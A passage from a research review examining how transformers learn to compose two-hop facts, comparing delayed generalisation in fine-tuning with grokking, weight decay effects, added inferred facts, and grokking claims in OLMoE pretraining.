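Ye and colleagues found that similarity between states was a better sign of success. As the model learned to join facts, its states for the same bridge entity became more alike across different questions. States from out-of-distribution facts later moved close to those from in-distribution facts, and the model could then use out-of-distribution facts as first hops. This may also explain why a new first hop worked at once in the looped models, if the new fact led to a state similar to the one the model already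 used for that entity.

The same need for practice appears when facts are written in ordinary sentences. Karmim and colleagues found that larger models did no better on people who had never appeared in two-hop statements during pretraining. Two-hop accuracy for these people was 1% in GPT-2 models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. A Llama-style model gave much the same results, with up to 78% accuracy on people who had appeared in such statements and at most 2% on the others.

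### Identity bridges for facts seen only alone

Lin and colleagues also tried their identity bridge, which maps each bridge entity to itself, in three 12-layer models with designs like those of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma. As in GPT-2, accuracy was close to 100% with one first-hop relation and lower with more. The team trained each model for 20 epochs, far fewer than the looped models needed.

They also left out some of the identity examples or replaced them with wrong ones. Accuracy then closely followed the share of correct identity examples that remained. Seeing that outputs match inputs for some entities apparently did not teach the model that they match for all entities. Each entity needed its own identity example, much as each fact in Ye and colleagues' experiments had to appear as a second hop in training.

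Lin and colleagues substantially restored accuracy on the harder datasets by strengthening regularisation, either with more weight decay or with smaller initial weights. The state for a subject and relation then moved closer to the state for the bridge entity, starting before accuracy rose. The two states did not become similar in an ordinary GPT-2 model without the extra regularisation. This suggests that regularisation can lead a model to represent the bridge entity in a consistent form, instead of relying only on a direct link from the subject to the answer. But the comparison of states uses a two-dimensional plot of six examples per setting, so it is weak evidence about how the model normally answers.

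Adding identity examples to single facts was also not enough for a one-layer model to answer three-hop questions. The model succeeded once its training data also included the two-hop questions within each three-hop chain.

Venuto and Venuto's method, which repeats single facts in the position of a second hop, worked fully with 200 entities. When they repeated only some of the out-of-distribution facts, accuracy improved only partly, which again suggests that each fact needs its own examples. With 2,000 entities, the model improved much more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended. At this size, repeating only some of the facts brought no improvement, though they note that longer training might have changed this.

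Their method could also help test the looped models of He and colleagues. Those models learned each new fact with its entity and relation in the first two positions, but a second hop has to use the bridge entity and relation one position later. Repeating the new facts in the later position during fine-tuning would show whether the position change contributes to the failure.

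## Whether the delay in fine-tuning is a form of grokking

A fine-tuned language model and a grokking network both memorise their training facts before they can answer questions that combine those facts. Dai and colleagues list grokking as related work but don't claim that the delay they observed is an example of it. The table compares their two kinds of run with the main run of Wang and colleagues, in which a small transformer grokked two-hop questions.

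| | Grokking run | Fine-tuning on one question's facts | Fine-tuning on 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretrained model | Pretrained model |
| Training data | 40,000 single facts, plus 7.2 inferred facts for each in-distribution fact | Two single facts | 1,000 single facts |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Length of training | Up to 2 million steps | 30 epochs (60 steps) | 50 epochs (5,000 steps) |
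| Time to generalise, relative to time to memorise | About 50 times | 1.4 to 3.3 times, in the runs that succeed | Never generalises fully |
| Two-hop questions answered at the end | Nearly all in-distribution, no out-of-distribution | 30–61% | 5–18% |
| Change inside the model | The second lookup forms in the upper layers | Patches between more and more pairs of layers give the right answer | Measured only after training |

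The delay in fine-tuning is much shorter, even relative to the time the models took to memorise their facts. However, the fine-tuning runs were too short to reveal a delay like the one in grokking. The models took 2.1 to 10.9 epochs on average to memorise the facts for one question. Fifty times as long would be roughly 100 to 550 epochs, but training stopped at 30. In the current version of the paper, a question also counts as generalised only after ten correct epochs in a row, rather than the three that $w = 2$ implies, so a success that begins after epoch 21 isn't counted. A model that still got a question wrong at epoch 30 might have got it right at epoch 300. Whether this is likely depends on what would cause the change.

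### How much weight decay can do

On the usual account of grokking, weight decay slowly removes memorised answers once a more efficient circuit can replace them. Apart from the gradient's contribution, each AdamW step multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. After $n$ steps, a weight that the gradient no longer maintains has shrunk to a fraction

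$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

of its original size. Wang and colleagues used $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, so over 700,000 steps such a weight shrinks to about 0.1% of its size. In the 1,000-fact runs of Dai and colleagues, with $\eta = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5,000 steps, it loses only 0.5%. In their runs on a single question, it loses about 0.001%. Weight decay therefore had practically no time to remove anything, and a setting of 0.1 would not have changed this much.

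With LoRA, weight decay acts only on the small added matrices, so it pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights rather than shrinking the weights as a whole.

Weak weight decay alone doesn't rule out grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without any weight decay, even as the overall size of their weights kept growing. Power and colleagues' best-known run also used no weight decay, though it took almost a million steps. But with or without weight decay, grokking requires a more efficient solution for training to favour.

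### Single facts leave nothing to save

Suppose the training data contain $A$ single facts and $I$ inferred facts. Memorising everything takes $A + I$ entries. A circuit with two lookups takes at most $2A$, when every fact needs a second copy in the upper layers. In that case, the circuit saves storage only if $I$ is larger than $A$. The ratio $I/A$ was 7.2 in the grokking run and zero in fine-tuning on single facts.

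The 1,000 facts in the larger fine-tuning runs are enough for 500 two-hop questions. Memorising the facts takes 1,000 entries. Storing them so that the model can join them takes 1,000 entries if training happens to put every second-hop fact in the upper layers from the start, or 1,500 if it has to add a copy of each. Since the second solution never takes fewer entries than memorising, the efficiency argument doesn't predict that the model will switch to it, however long it trains.

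Adding more single facts doesn't change the ratio, so by this argument it shouldn't help either. Dai and colleagues varied the number of facts for Qwen2.5-3B from 10 to 10,000. Two-hop accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% with 100 or more facts. It was 40% with 10 facts, but that run had only five two-hop questions.

The test questions are also out-of-distribution, because each of the two facts in a question appears in the fine-tuning data only on its own. Standard transformers trained from scratch never learned to answer such questions.

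The fine-tuned models did answer some of these questions, so they must have relied on something that the networks trained from scratch lacked. Some of their success on single questions may come from the small number of possible answers. The rest probably comes from circuits formed during pretraining, as Feng and colleagues' account suggests.

Balesni and colleagues' models failed on invented couples, which fits this explanation because pretraining can't have prepared a circuit for a bridge entity like Hay. The joined facts about other couples gave a ratio of only 0.5, and the test couples would have been out-of-distribution at any ratio. The grokking results therefore give little reason to expect that longer training would have helped.

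### What the two delays have in common

The case for relating the two delays is strongest for the late phase of grokking, when the model becomes able to use facts it has seen only on their own as first hops. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues patched in a bridge entity's state from another fact, the patches worked first with states from in-distribution facts and later with states from out-of-distribution facts. Each time, accuracy on the corresponding test questions rose over the same period.

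In that phase, a stored fact connects to a path that already exists. The fine-tuning maps of Dai and colleagues suggest something similar, with a path that pretraining supplied. In both cases, a measurement inside the model changes gradually while the model's answers are still wrong.

The much shorter delay is not a strong objection to this comparison, because a pretrained model has less to build and its circuits can change quickly. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the connections in GPT-2 Small's knowledge circuits changed during ten epochs of continued training on new facts.

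A more serious difference is that the training data in the grokking experiments contained two-hop questions throughout, which kept rewarding the model for using the path and for representing bridge entities consistently. Fine-tuning on single facts rewards neither. A fact becomes available to the path only as a side effect of the model learning to recite it, which may be why most facts never do.

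Late improvement is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since He and colleagues saw it in a model with no readable bridge entity ("fake grokking"). So the delay in fine-tuning resembles the part of grokking where an isolated fact connects late to an existing circuit, but it doesn't appear to involve the part where a more efficient circuit forms and replaces memorised answers.

Researchers could test this by continuing the single-question runs for several hundred epochs at different strengths of weight decay. In grokking, more weight decay shortens the delay, up to a point. If fine-tuning only connects facts to existing circuits, more weight decay should have little effect on the delay, and under LoRA it might undo the connection.

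### Adding inferred facts to real data

If the missing inferred facts are the obstacle, adding them should help. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried this in *Grokking in the Wild* with facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia. The benchmark has about one inferred fact for every two single facts, a ratio of 0.5. Citing the earlier work on synthetic facts, the paper gives approximate threshold ratios of 3.6 for slow generalisation and 18 for fast generalisation.

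They raised the ratio of inferred facts to single facts by having a language model write more facts and questions. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they increased the single facts from 120 to 1,000 and the inferred facts from 60 to 8,000, a ratio of 8. For composition questions, which require following a chain of two or three relations, they increased the single facts from 200 to 800 and the inferred facts from 100 to 5,000, a ratio of 6.25.

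They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch with a weight decay of 1, ten times as strong as in the synthetic experiment. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the facts were short triplets.

| Training data | Comparison: in-distribution | Comparison: out-of-distribution | Composition: in-distribution | Composition: out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
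| Original | – | 59 | – | 3 |
| With added facts | 100 | 96 | 93 | 7 |

Accuracy on out-of-distribution comparisons rose long after the model had fitted its training data, but only with the added facts. An accuracy of 59% is not far above guessing on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on out-of-distribution chains barely changed. Models trained on synthetic facts showed the same contrast between comparing and chaining.

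Abramov and colleagues give two definitions of an out-of-distribution question. In one place, it is a question whose facts never appear in any training question, and in another, it is a new combination of entities and relations. The comparison would have to use the first, stricter definition to show that facts seen only on their own benefit from the added data.

The two groups also use the word "grokking" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for the delayed rise in accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions. Abramov and colleagues use it for a delayed rise on out-of-distribution questions, so by their standard the model did not grok composition. They interpret its 93% accuracy on in-distribution chains as memorisation, although a high score on combinations missing from the training data normally counts as generalisation.

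The paper's headline accuracy of 95% to 100% applies only to comparisons. The model averaged 52% across both kinds of out-of-distribution question, below the 60% that OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini scored on the whole dataset. Training on full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of triplets was slower and produced only modest out-of-distribution gains.

Some of the added facts were false. Abramov and colleagues argue that this can even help, because it forces the model to rely on relations instead of memorised answers. But they leave a proper study of how this affects factual accuracy to future work, and anyone fine-tuning a model to teach it facts has good reason to avoid false ones.

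The method also differs greatly from ordinary fine-tuning. Training ran for up to 300,000 steps, or about 26,000 passes through the 5,800 composition examples. The scores are for the best of three runs, each of which took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The model had no pretraining, so the experiment shows how inferred facts affect learning from real data, but not how they affect a pretrained model.

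Abramov and colleagues also derive a limit on how many inferred facts a set of single facts can supply. If the facts connect entities at random and each entity has $b$ facts on average, there are about $b$ two-hop facts for each single fact. The synthetic data has 20 facts per entity, so its ratio of two-hop facts to single facts can reach about 20. The part of the biomedical graph that Dai and colleagues used has 50,653 relations among 22,193 entities, or 2.3 per entity. By this estimate, its ratio would be about 2.3, which is below 3.6, even if training covered every two-hop question.

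Real graphs are not random, and entities with many connections, such as IGFBP3, raise the number of two-hop facts. The full biomedical graph is also much denser, with about 63 relations per entity. But a sparse set of new facts may not contain enough questions that join them. The model then also needs more single facts that connect the same entities.

### Claims of grokking in large language models

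Dai and colleagues write that researchers have recently confirmed grokking in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning of large transformers, but the evidence they cite for a large model comes from pretraining. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model sends a token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts.

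Pretraining usually passes through its data only about once, so the original definition of grokking doesn't apply directly. Li and colleagues count a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it becomes low and stays close to its final value. They call it grokking when scores on a related benchmark start to rise long after this point. In each of four domains, they grouped 10,000 training texts by when the model memorised them, then matched the groups with benchmark questions on similar topics.

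The matched benchmark scores rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. The delay also differed between domains. Mathematics and programming scores rose only after the model had memorised many more texts than it needed for common-sense questions. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because different groups of data go through it at different times.

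Their evidence for a delay is open to several objections. They mainly analysed questions that the model answered consistently by the end of pretraining, and grouped them by when it began to do so, so every group had to show a rise at some point. A low loss on a text also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has memorised it, since, as they acknowledge, the loss can be low before the model has trained on the text because it has learned from similar ones. Most importantly, pretraining kept supplying new text, so a late improvement could have come from new examples, which a grokking experiment rules out by keeping the data the same.

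They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on instructions with LoRA before testing it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) objects that this makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining alone. That study looks for delayed generalisation in grammar instead, using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Researchers can score such pairs from a model's probabilities without fine-tuning it.

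The measurements inside OLMoE are more relevant to the comparison with fine-tuning. After the model had memorised a group of texts, similar texts increasingly passed through the same experts, especially in the lower layers. The choice of experts also became more consistent from one layer to the next. This resembles how states for the same bridge entity become more alike as small models learn to combine facts. Both routing measures correlated strongly with benchmark scores, with absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But each correlation was calculated from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

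*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* (ICLR 2026) defines grokking more broadly, as an abrupt end to memorisation during training, and forgetting as the rapid loss of earlier skills. Its hypothesis is that grokking occurs exactly when a model's circuits become more stable across the subtasks of a task, and forgetting when they become less stable. It reports supporting evidence from Llama-3.2-1B on factual retrieval, reasoning and tests of bias.

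This definition doesn't require a long delay after the model has fitted its data, so the result can't show that the lag in fine-tuning is grokking in the original sense. But the measure needs only training data, and Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the same model. Applying the measure to their runs would show whether circuits become more stable just before a model starts to use its new facts.

### When to train longer and when to add inferred facts

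A few more epochs after memorisation are worth trying when fine-tuning a model on single facts, especially when the new facts lead to entities the model knows well from pretraining. Testing the model after every epoch on two-hop questions kept out of training will show whether the extra epochs help. If two-hop accuracy stays flat after memorisation, as it did in the Qwen models that Dai and colleagues trained on academic facts, nothing in the grokking experiments suggests that hundreds more epochs on the same single facts would help.

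Much longer training makes more sense when the data contain many inferred facts about the same entities, but the decision to stop should still be based on accuracy on held-out questions. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a GPT-2 model that grokked and then lost much of its test accuracy as training continued, while its training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. In a simpler network, weight decay reduced this late drop in test accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

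If a model has to use a new fact as the second hop and answer without chain of thought, its training data must include inferred facts that use the new fact as their second hop. Even looped models may need many of these inferred facts. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that its looped models failed on out-of-distribution questions when the data had only two or four two-hop sentences per single fact.

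Adding a modest number of two-hop questions during fine-tuning may also come too late. Karmim and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 on single facts alone, then used LoRA to train it on both single-fact and two-hop questions. Two-hop accuracy rose from 1% to only 8% for the people the questions covered and stayed at 1% for everyone else. With full fine-tuning, the model fitted the questions about the first group but forgot facts about the others.

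Training on two-hop text can also reduce recall of single facts. In one pretraining run, 70% of the data consisted of two-hop statements about one group, and GPT-2's recall of single facts about the other group fell to 40%. Recall stayed at 99% in a Llama-style model trained on the same format, so the loss isn't inevitable, but the GPT-2 result is a reason to test single-fact recall too.

Balesni and colleagues' results with chain of thought suggest that single facts may be enough if the model can write out its reasoning before it answers.
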